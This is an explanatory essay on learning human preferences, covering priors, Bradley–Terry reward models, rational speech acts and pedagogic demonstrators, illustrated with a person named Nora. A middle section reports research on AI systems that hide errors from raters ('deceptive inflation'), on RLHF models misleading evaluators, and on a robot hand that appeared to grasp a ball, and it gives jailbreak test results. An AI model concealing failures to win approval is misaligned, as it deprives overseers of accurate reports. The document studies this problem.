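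A *sparsity* prior favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, as if people cared about a few results and were indifferent to the rest, which seems plausible for someone walking to the kitchen. The three explanations of Nora's walk down the corridor fit her behaviour equally well, so the prior determines which is most probable. A common sparsity prior, the Laplace distribution, makes a reward function less probable as the sum of its scores grows, ignoring minus signs. That sum is 1 if she wants to arrive, 4.8 if she wants to get closer and 0.361 if she merely dislikes turning back. With the distribution's scale set to 1, the observer will consider it about 1.9 times as likely that she dislikes turning back as that she wants to reach the kitchen. A prior that counted the non-zero scores would favour arriving, which has one, over turning back, which has two. The observer's conclusion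 about whether Nora wants to be in the kitchen therefore depends on which prior is used to express the idea that people care about few things.

A *smoothness* prior gives similar scores to similar states. Ramachandran and Amir used one that links neighbouring states in an adventure game. Suppose that, for Nora, the prior gives tea and a convincing substitute the same average score of zero and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.9. If the observer learns that tea scores 1, his best guess for the substitute is 0.9. That would be sensible for two blends of tea, but it's a bad guess if she wants only real tea or is allergic to something in the substitute. Similarity also depends on which features the designer measures, and the two drinks may differ only in a feature that he left out.

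A *simplicity* prior can help an observer who already knows Nora's planner choose among rewards, but it can't separate what she wants from how badly she plans. It favours "wants tea" over "wants tea except on the 200th day of the year", which takes longer to describe. This resembles Lewis's presumption in favour of natural properties, and both would count against his example of a desire about Mondays and even numbers of weeks.

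Simplicity differs from Lewis's naturalness, however. How short a description is depends on the language, whereas Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. An objective ranking would tell a designer which language to use, but it might not suit human wants. Money, kosher food and a kept promise are easy to describe in English but very hard to describe in the terms of physics, where Lewis looked for the most natural properties. Simplicity also doesn't rule out a craving for a saucer of mud, which is as easy to describe as a craving for a cup of tea. Lewis excluded it on the separate ground that nobody could make sense of it. A designer could get a similar result from a prior based on what other people want, since hardly anyone wants mud.

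De Font-Reaulx (2025) instead argues that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He thinks it can do this because human values have a rational structure, in which people value many things because of other things they value. If Nora takes the umbrella because she wants to look smart at an interview, she will probably also want a taxi, a covered walkway and somewhere to dry her shoes. A table that scores each state separately would miss these connections.

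This is more realistic than a prior that treats every state separately, and it makes better use of limited data. But inferring whether Nora wants a taxi from her concern for the interview requires knowing her beliefs about taxis. It also requires knowing that she took the umbrella for the interview and not because she hates being wet, and a single morning's choice is consistent with both explanations.

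### When more data helps

Evidence will eventually outweigh almost any prior if two hypotheses predict different behaviour in situations that keep coming up, and one of them is right. This happened with the observer who started out doubtful that Nora wanted tea. But no amount of evidence will outweigh the prior if the hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

After a million walks down the same corridor, the observer with the Laplace prior will still think it 1.9 times as likely that Nora dislikes turning back as that she wants to be in the kitchen. The data will have made him almost certain of how she walks and eliminated every reward that predicts something else, but the relative probabilities he assigns to the remaining rewards will be exactly what they were before he met her.

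He could try to improve his prior by first studying a thousand other people in corridors. If he only watched them walk, he would learn how often people turn back but not how many of them wanted to reach the kitchen, because each walk fits the same three explanations.

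## What does a reward model trained on comparisons represent?

The observer in the corridor could also ask people what they prefer. He could show Nora two short clips, one of somebody stepping from C into the kitchen and one of somebody stepping from A to B. If she compares clips by the total reward in each, the three explanations of her walk predict different choices. With β at 1, she will choose the kitchen clip 73% of the time if she wants to arrive, 13% if she wants to get closer, and 50% if she only dislikes turning back. Asking her this one question enough times could therefore distinguish the three explanations, which watching a million walks could not do.

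Comparisons can do this because they pair things that people never have to choose between. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem of Skalse and colleagues about the ideal case. If raters see everything that happens and follow the Boltzmann formula, unlimited comparisons between whole sequences of events determine the total reward of every sequence, up to an added constant. That is enough to determine the best policy. But real raters don't see everything, and they may not compare sequences by adding up rewards.

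### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, and it depends only on the gap between their scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

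Training adjusts the scores to reduce the *loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the model gives a 73% probability that a rater will choose A. If she chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores. When three raters in four prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, because the model's probability for A then matches the raters' 75%. The average loss is 0.56 at that gap, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 0.80 if the gap is 3, so an overconfident model can have a higher loss than one that scores A and B equally.

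As with Karl's utilities, the data don't determine where zero is. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero, but an arbitrary zero can lead to badly wrong behavior when a machine controls how long a task lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid on which the machine loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal. If you add 2 to the reward for every step, comparisons between clips of equal length don't change, but the machine now gains a point for each step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. For a language model whose raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, so an answer about kettles that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about taxes that scores 1.

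In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read one or two sentences describing a task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds over each. They could call two clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The model also assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time:

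P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

The adjustment accounts for people's constant chance of slipping up, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, when two clips' scores differ by 10, a wrong answer should happen about once in 22,000 comparisons and has a loss of 10. The adjustment limits the loss from any single answer to about 3, so one careless click can't distort the scores much. But it assumes that slips are equally likely to favour either clip, so it doesn't help if most raters misjudge the same clip in the same way.

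### Feedback as a choice

The framework that Jeon and colleagues use for all kinds of feedback rests on the same formula. In a *reward-rational choice*, a person picks option c with

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the options and the *grounding*, which links each option to behaviour.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
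|---|---|---|
| Comparing clips | The two clips | What happens in the chosen clip |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching a robot off | Off, or leaving it running | What it did so far, then standing still; or its whole planned path |
| Praise or blame | +1 or −1 | For praise, what it did; for blame, what she expected it to do |

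The last row shows how much the grounding matters. If Nora expects very little of her robot, she may praise it for bringing lukewarm tea. Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, her praise means only that lukewarm tea was better than she expected. A designer who thought she was judging by a fixed standard would conclude that she likes lukewarm tea.

The general claim about feedback is hard to test because a designer can often make awkward behaviour fit by changing the options or the grounding. Comparisons are the easiest case to test because the rater sees both options, but even then she might not be judging what actually happened.

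### The hand in front of the ball

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Some raters, judging from videos, approved when the hand was only in front of the ball because they thought it was holding it. Did the resulting score represent grasping the ball, or appearing to grasp it from that camera's angle?

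Raters approve of clips that fit somebody else's description of the task, so the score may not represent what they want themselves. Contractors probably don't care, for example, whether a simulated hand grasps a ball. They can also only judge a clip by what they think is happening in it. If the hand always looked as if it was holding the ball when it was, and otherwise looked that way only when it was in front of the ball, the comparisons would fit "grasped" with some errors, or "grasped or in front of the ball" with hardly any. This is the disjunction problem again, and Bradley–Terry training favours whichever reading predicts the raters' answers better.

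Fodor's account would give different answers for the raters and the network. The raters approve of the hand in front of the ball only because it looks like a grasp. If they learned to tell the difference, they would stop approving of it but still approve of real grasps, so grasping is what they approve of. The network has learned to score both positions highly, and no comparison marks either as a mistake. A designer could add a second camera, much as Whyte imagined improving a person's senses, but he would need to know that the ball's position mattered before he could decide where to put the camera.

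Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what a machine does. They assume that a rater forms beliefs about what happened and then chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, based on the total reward she expects given those beliefs. A standard reward model fitted to her choices learns how good each sequence of events *looks* to her.

One of their examples, simplified here with invented numbers, involves an assistant that installs software. A working installation is worth 1 point, a broken one −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. Half of all attempts break something, so an attempt is worth −2 on average and the assistant should leave the computer alone. But it can also attempt the installation and suppress any error messages. The rater sees only a log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried,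 so she values an empty log at −0.5.

| What the assistant does | True average | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries, and shows errors | −2 | −2 |
| Tries, and hides errors | −2 | 0.25 |

A machine trained on her comparisons would learn to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the machine gains score by making raters overestimate it. They call the opposite fault *overjustification*, in which the machine sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next one. They prove that when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Training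 a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem.

The assistant is a toy example, but Lang and Forré cite experiments with real language models and people. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback could mislead people who had too little time or expertise to check the answers, and so seem to perform better than they did. This is good evidence that people can approve of a model's answer when it has failed at the task, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

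### Giving credit for what the rater believed

If the designer knew what a rater believed was happening, he could treat her approval as approval of that. Lang and Forré point out that someone who approves of the hand in front of the ball, believing it has grasped the ball, has still revealed that she likes grasping.

They describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as "ball grasped". Suppose a rater gives 3 points to a video when she believes that the hand has grasped the ball, and 1 point when she believes that it has grasped the ball and broken a vase. The designer can infer that grasping is worth 3 and breaking a vase −2. A hand that broke the vase without grasping the ball should therefore score −2, even if she gave it 1 because she wrongly believed that it had also grasped the ball. But if she always believed that the two things had happened together, the designer would know only that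 the pair was worth 1. In general, her beliefs must vary enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination of features that can really occur.

This can fail even when he knows her beliefs perfectly. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The rater's comparisons therefore determine only an average score for the two kinds of success, just as Nora's presses of an unreliable lever determined only the average reward per press. A reward function could give a huge score to success with the errors suppressed and still fit all her answers. Lang and colleagues tried four versions of their examples with simulated raters. A learner that allowed for the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method found it in none.

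Finding out what raters believe is harder. Lang and Forré note that one can always describe a rater with a single feature, "goodness", and say that she scores each video by how much goodness she believes it contains. This description fits any feedback, but a designer can't use it without knowing how much goodness every real outcome contains. So the method needs features that the designer can identify without already knowing what the rater values. That seems feasible for balls and vases, but less so for a feature like "respectful".

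Instead of an exact list of the rater's features, the designer could use a richer list, provided that her features are weighted sums of his and that the result leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest taking such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained network. The designer would then face the disjunction problem again, because he would have to know whether part of that network represented "grasped" or "looks grasped".

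### Do people add up rewards?

The prediction about Nora's two clips depended on the assumption that people compare clips by summed reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. One clip might end just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall, while in another a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

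They propose that people compare clips by regret, measured over the actions in a clip instead of a whole policy. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a situation to someone who acts as well as possible from then on. The car heading for the wall has a very low V\* at the end, so its regret is high. When results depend on luck, the regret model judges the decision by what it could be expected to bring, so a winning lottery ticket can still be a bad purchase. Summed reward would favour the clip with the winning ticket.

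Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so they knew the reward function. They removed participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for giving each clip a 50% chance.

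The regret model clearly did better, but neither did very well. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which gets harder as the task becomes less familiar.

In Nora's corridor, both clips show the best available step, so both have zero regret whichever explanation is true. If she compares by regret, all three explanations predict that she will choose the kitchen clip half the time, so the observer learns nothing from her choice.

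If he still assumes summed reward, he will make a mistake that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes, treating how far each step falls short of the best one as the reward for that step. In the corridor, apart from an arbitrary constant, this gives the rewards of someone who doesn't care about the kitchen and only dislikes turning back. If somebody moved the kitchen to A, a machine with those rewards would still avoid walking toward it.

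This mistake is less likely with chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites work that derives the main method of training language models on human feedback from either assumption. When raters compare complete answers to the same prompt, both assumptions lead to the same predictions, because the answers start from the same point and nothing follows them. The predictions differ when raters see only part of a long task, such as an hour of an AI agent's work on a piece of software.

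### Tea, coffee and water

So far we have assumed one rater, or several who agree. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the model *hidden context*. This includes who the rater is, what instructions she had and what mood she was in.

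They prove that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. Suppose ten raters compare three drinks in pairs, and each always chooses the drink she values more.

| | Value to six raters | Value to four raters | Average value | Borda count |
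|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Coffee | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Tea has the highest average value, and six of the ten raters prefer it to each of the other drinks. But coffee wins 40% of its comparisons with tea and all of its comparisons with water, an average of 70%, compared with 60% for tea. With water's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.5 for coffee and 1.2 for tea, so a machine that maximised the score would serve coffee.

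If the designer left out water, tea would win. The six tea drinkers could also make tea win by claiming to prefer water to coffee, which would cut coffee's Borda count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

The comparisons don't establish that the model should have chosen tea. If coffee were worth 20 and water 10 to the four raters, all their comparisons would stay the same, but coffee would have the highest average value, at 11. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these. When the hidden differences amount to noise that affects every option in the same way, the learned ranking does match the ranking by average value, under fairly mild conditions.

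They also measured the effect of hidden context in a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the set and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

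| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the harmless half judged helpfulness no better than chance. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a score depends on the question raters were answering, and that mixing two questions produces a score that doesn't reliably predict the answer to either.

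Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the jailbreaks. It matched raters' judgments of helpfulness 66.2% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary model.

The pooled scores rank coffee first, tea second and water last, but none of the ten raters has those preferences, since six put tea first and the other four put it last. It is hard to see whose desire the pooled ranking could be. Tan and colleagues think pooling is the wrong aim because it treats judgements about a particular norm, such as harmlessness, as people's preferences all things considered. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

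A designer might still use pooled comparisons as a starting guess about a new principal. If Nora is like the ten raters, there is a 60% chance that she prefers tea to coffee. But the fitted scores put that chance at about 42%, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the raters' choices. A model that learned a range of scores for each drink could at least record that people disagree sharply about tea, which would be a good reason to ask her.

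## How does a listener model get from an instruction to a goal?

If someone asks Nora what she wants, her answer will usually leave a lot out. People fill the gaps by thinking about why a speaker chose particular words rather than others. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman built a probability model of this reasoning, the Rational Speech Act model.

### A blue square and a blue circle

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". She says "blue", which is true of two objects, but the square seems the better guess because she could have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

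*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* works through this example in three steps. It starts with a *literal listener*, who knows only what the words mean and gives equal probability to every object a word is true of. He gives each of the two blue objects a probability of 0.5 when he hears "blue", and gives the only circle a probability of 1 when he hears "circle".

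The *speaker* chooses a word by considering its effect on the literal listener. If L₀(s | u) is the probability he would give to object s after hearing word u, then she uses that word for that object with probability

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(s | u) − cost(u)])

A word's cost is the effort of saying it, and α is the speaker's rationality, like β in the Boltzmann formula. If α is 1 and every word's cost is 0, the probability that she says a word is proportional to L₀. For the blue circle, L₀ is 1 for "circle" and 0.5 for "blue", so she says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, L₀ is 0.5 for both "blue" and "square", so she says "blue" half the time.

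The *pragmatic listener* then applies Bayes' theorem to the speaker. If he thought the objects equally likely beforehand, the probability that "blue" refers to the square is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

A speaker with an α of 4 says "blue" for the circle only one time in 17, so the listener's probability for the square rises to about 0.89.

He needs to know several things to get these numbers. The table varies those things one at a time, keeping α at 1 except in the second row.

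| Assumption | Probability that "blue" refers to the blue square |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 |
| The speaker's rationality, α, is 4 | 0.89 |
| "Circle" takes more effort to say (a cost of 0.69) | 0.50 |
| The speaker doesn't know the word "circle" | 0.33 |
| The circle was twice as likely as the square beforehand | 0.43 |
| "Blue" is also true of green things | 0.48 |

In the fourth row, the guess reverses because the speaker doesn't have the word "circle". She has to say "blue" whenever she means the circle, but says it only half the time when she means the blue square. A listener who thinks she knows the word and has an α of 4 will be 89% confident in the square, when the correct probability is one third. Observers of demonstrations had the same difficulty with options they couldn't see, but here the missing options are things the speaker might have said, which a recording wouldn't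 show.

### From objects to rewards

To infer what someone wants, the listener replaces the three objects with possible reward functions. He also needs a new account of what the speaker is trying to do, since telling someone which mushroom to pick isn't the same as telling him what makes a mushroom good.

*How to talk so AI will learn* uses that example. A guide advises tourists picking mushrooms, and each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as being spotted or blue. The guide can give an instruction ("pick the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). An instruction works well for a tourist who will visit only the patch in front of them, but a description is more useful to one who will go on to patches the guide can't see. If the tourist will visit H patches, the guide in the model gives the visible patch a weight of 1/H when choosing what to say,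 and the unknown patches share the rest.

A listener can reason backwards from this. An instruction suggests the guide was thinking about one patch, so he shouldn't infer much from it about mushrooms in general. A description suggests she was thinking further ahead.

In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists by choosing phrases from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the other tourists, as the model predicts. A literal listener who followed their advice would earn an average of 0.79 points on a new patch, out of a possible 1.75. A pragmatic listener who inferred both the reward function and how far ahead the guide was thinking would earn 0.94. A pragmatic listener who knew the true number of patches would earn slightly less, 0.93, because people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the researchers had fixed the number.

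Participants also departed from the model by regularly choosing the true description even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. The model's guide cares only about what the tourist picks, so she will exaggerate if it helps, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. A listener who knew that participants often preferred the truth could have learned more from what they said.

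Lin and colleagues tested their flight-booking model with pairs of players. One player received random preferences over eight flight features, such as price and airline, and described to her partner the flight she wanted. The pairs produced 2,568 messages over 813 games. The model gives equal weight to the current booking and to later ones when it interprets a message. It then has to choose the best of three new flights.

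The combined model chose correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Treating messages only as pointers to a flight gave 52.8%, and treating them only as descriptions of preferences gave 57.8%. Most of the improvement over pointers therefore came from taking people's words as evidence of what they like, and combining the two approaches added 1.3 points. The score is modest, since a model that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the others would get 60.2%. The test also used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers might be harder to understand.

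Both of these studies simplify the reasoning by limiting what people can say or which sentences the model considers. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people type whatever they liked. A learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who could see the shapes' values sent messages after each round. About 63% of rounds included praise or criticism ("Good job"), 34% descriptions of the shapes, and only 6% remarks about what the learner should have done.

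The program estimates how positive a message is and which features it concerns. "Good job" concerns everything the learner has just collected, while "I think Yellow is bad" concerns only yellow. The program then looks for feature values that would explain the praise and blame. A version called "pragmatic" adds two rules of thumb. If the teacher mentions something without saying whether it is good, the program treats it as good. If she doesn't mention a feature, the program lowers that feature's value, on the assumption that people mention what is worth collecting.

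When new teachers worked with these programs, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their own scores. Two crude assumptions about what people leave out therefore closed most of the gap between the literal program and human learners. Unlike the Rational Speech Act model, the pragmatic program never considers what else the teacher could have typed, so the result supports the general idea that omissions carry information more than it supports any particular formula for using them.

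In all three experiments, the researchers told people what to want, which let them check the answers. Because Lin and colleagues drew the preferences at random, they could also assume that every set was equally likely. But a traveller booking her own holiday may not know how much she would pay to avoid a stopover.

### Words and actions together

Nora often speaks while she is acting, and her words and actions together can show what she wants much more clearly than either alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that uses both. In one of the paper's puzzles, a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The person walks a few steps and asks the assistant for the red key, but there are three red keys.

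For each gem, the assistant works out how the two of them could get it together. It assumes that she follows such a joint plan with Boltzmann noise and mentions a few of the important steps in it. It then calculates

P(gem | steps, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(steps | gem) × P(words | gem)

A language model supplies part of the last term by estimating how likely she would be to phrase a particular request in those words. If her steps make sense only if she wants the yellow gem, the assistant fetches the red key to help her reach it. If several gems remain possible, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which may be to open a door that leads to two of them.

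If the assistant has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of their joint plan, it will infer that she wants a gem she can get without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by not counting the assistant's own actions as evidence of her goal.

Over 30 puzzles, the assistant gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74. Using only her words, it averaged 0.55, and using only her steps, 0.31, barely better than guessing among four. People who saw the same puzzles averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that could interpret images, averaged 0.29, though that is weak evidence about current models. The researchers wrote the puzzles to include requests that context would clear up, so the results show how much context can help but not how often it does. The assistant was also given the four possible goals and started by assigning them equal probability.

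### Language models as speakers and listeners

A designer can list every word a speaker might have used if there are only four, but not if the speaker can use all of English. A language model can generate the alternatives instead. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that gets a set of possible utterances from a language model, uses separate calls to judge how well each would fit the context, and then samples one in a Bayesian way. But a listener built like this would compare what Nora said with the alternatives the language model generated, which may be very different from what she could have said if she is five years old or speaking her third language.

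A pragmatic listener's accuracy depends on how well it models the speaker, so it also matters whether language models choose their words as people do. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ma and colleagues that models that handle both images and text tend to include unnecessary details when describing an object and often still fail to pick it out. The 2026 paper trained such a model with simulated listeners, using estimates of where a person would look while hearing each description. Human listeners then found the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0.

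Suppose a listener used the wordy model to predict what Nora would say. The model would predict something like "the blue square on the left next to the circle", so it would give "blue" alone a low probability whichever object she meant. The listener can infer that she would have said "circle" if she had meant the circle only if she is economical with words. A model that interprets sentences well may not produce them well. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) is about asymmetries between the two abilities.

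Another option is to train one network to go directly from the instruction to the goal. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) contrasts approaches like this with the Rational Speech Act model, which begins with a literal interpretation and then adds context. With a single network, nobody has to specify word meanings, α or a prior. Its answers still depend on assumptions about speakers that it learned in training, but a designer can't change one of those assumptions and see the effect, as was possible for "blue" in the table.

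### Is she teaching or just getting on with it?

The pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker is trying to help it understand. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when this assumption is wrong. They studied demonstrations rather than speech, but the reasoning is the same.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. A *literal* person is only trying to get where she is going, so if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to use either. A *pedagogic* person is teaching, so if grass is allowed, she always walks on it to make this clear. The robot then sees someone walk on the pavement. If it started with even odds and assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of one third that grass is allowed. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden,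 which is a mistake if she took the pavement for no particular reason.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations always come in this order, from best to worst for both parties:

1. a teacher whom the robot treats as a teacher
2. a teacher whom the robot treats as literal
3. a literal person whom the robot treats as literal
4. a literal person whom the robot treats as a teacher

Neighbouring combinations can tie. A robot does best when it is right about the person, so the first combination ranks above the second and the third above the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because the proof assumes that teaching a literal robot helps, or at least does no harm.

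They conclude that it is safer to treat people as literal, which is true if "safer" means having the better worst case. But the order of the four payoffs doesn't determine which mistake loses more. Suppose the payoff from a teacher is 10 if treated as a teacher and 2 if treated as literal, while the payoff from a literal person is 1 if treated as literal and 0 if treated as a teacher. Treating a teacher as literal then loses 8 points, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses only 1. A designer who thought the two sorts of people equally common would do better to assume that everyone was teaching.

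Their evidence from real people is more worrying for that designer. They used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed people were literal inferred the rules slightly more accurately than the robot that assumed they were teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The robot that assumed teaching did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, as the theorem requires, so the real teachers evidently taught in some other way.

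Some of the people may not have been teaching, but that isn't enough to explain the result. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population like that, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by only ten percentage points. Letting the robot use a mixture of the two models didn't help, even though the mixture predicted people's behaviour much better.

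This led them to a more general point, that one model can be better than another at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. A version of their proof can be set in a café. Of three customers who want coffee, two say "coffee" and one says "something hot". Of six who want tea, four say "tea" and two say "something hot". An accurate model has both groups saying "something hot" a third of the time. An inaccurate model differs only in having tea drinkers say it two thirds of the time. If both models start with tea and coffee equally likely, then given "something hot", the accurate model puts the probability of tea at a half and the inaccurate one puts it at two thirds. Two of the three customers who said "something hot" wanted tea, so the inaccurate model makes the better inference.

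The inaccurate model gives two thirds only because its mistake about how people speak cancels a mistake in the prior. Tea drinkers are twice as common in this café, and with a prior that reflected this, the accurate model would also give two thirds. Designers rarely know the right prior, so besides checking that a speaker model predicts people's words, they also need to check its inferences against cases where they know what people wanted.

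The language experiments give more support to the assumption of cooperation. Pragmatic listeners did better than literal ones with both the mushrooms and the coloured shapes. But the researchers had given those speakers the job of helping a learner, and plenty of speech isn't meant to help the listener. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes the Rational Speech Act framework as resting on a "cooperative-rationalist conception of communication". A customer who tells a shop assistant she wants "something cheap" may be willing to pay more and hope the assistant doesn't find out.

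It seems better for the robot to be uncertain about whether the person is cooperating. If it thinks the person on the pavement is as likely to be literal as to be teaching, it gives a 0.2 probability that grass is allowed, and it can still change its mind if she steps onto the lawn. *How to talk so AI will learn* treats the guide's foresight as uncertain in the same way, partly in response to Milli and Dragan. This worked there because the guide's choice between an instruction and a description was a clue to what the guide was doing, but a walk along the pavement contains no such clue.

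### What the literal listener already knows

The pragmatic listener bases all its inferences on the literal listener, who already knows which objects "blue" describes. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines the game by a set of meanings, a set of utterances and a lexicon that connects them. The mushroom study also assumes that both sides know what the words refer to, and leaves dropping that assumption to future work. In the gem puzzles, the language model connects English sentences to commands such as "pick up key 1", but "key 1" refers to a particular key because the researchers set up the simulation that way.

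A machine could try to learn what words mean from how people use them, but it would then face the disjunction problem for words. If Nora sometimes calls the convincing substitute "tea", the machine has to determine whether those uses are mistakes. If her desires are also unknown, it has the same problem as Lewis's interpreter, who has to work out Karl's meanings and desires together.

Nora can still say, "I want real tea, even if I couldn't tell the difference." A listener who trusts her and understands "real tea" then learns something that her choices between tea and an undetectable substitute could never reveal. The model explains how such a listener can work out which of several goals she has, even from much vaguer hints. It assumes that the goals and her words are already about something.

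## Are the assumptions descriptions of people or norms?

An observer who learns from Nora's choices assumes that they mostly serve what she wants, and a listener who learns from her words assumes that she picks them for a purpose. Both treat her as roughly rational. "Roughly rational" can mean several things, and the differences become clear when somebody keeps making the same mistake. Suppose Nora forgets her tea almost every morning for a year.

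As an *empirical generalisation*, the claim is that people usually do what will get them what they want. Psychologists could discover that this is false, and Nora's year is slight evidence against it. As a *modelling idealisation*, the claim is like a physicist's decision to ignore air resistance. A designer who uses Boltzmann rationality may know that nobody chooses that way and claim only that the errors are too small to matter for his purpose. In that case, Nora's year shows that the model is too inaccurate for her tea, though it may still be accurate enough for her route to work.

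Some philosophers treat rough rationality as a *condition on having desires at all*. On this view, a state that never inclined anyone to do anything about tea, whatever they believed, wouldn't be a desire for tea. Nora's forgetfulness is consistent with this claim, because she still buys tea and boils the water. Finally, rationality can be a *standard that people ought to meet*. Nora's year of cold tea means that she falls short of this standard, but it isn't evidence against the standard.

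Whichever of these a designer has in mind, he also has to ask whether a machine should give Nora what she wants. It might correctly infer that she wants a cigarette, or a look at her neighbour's post, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone should help her get it.

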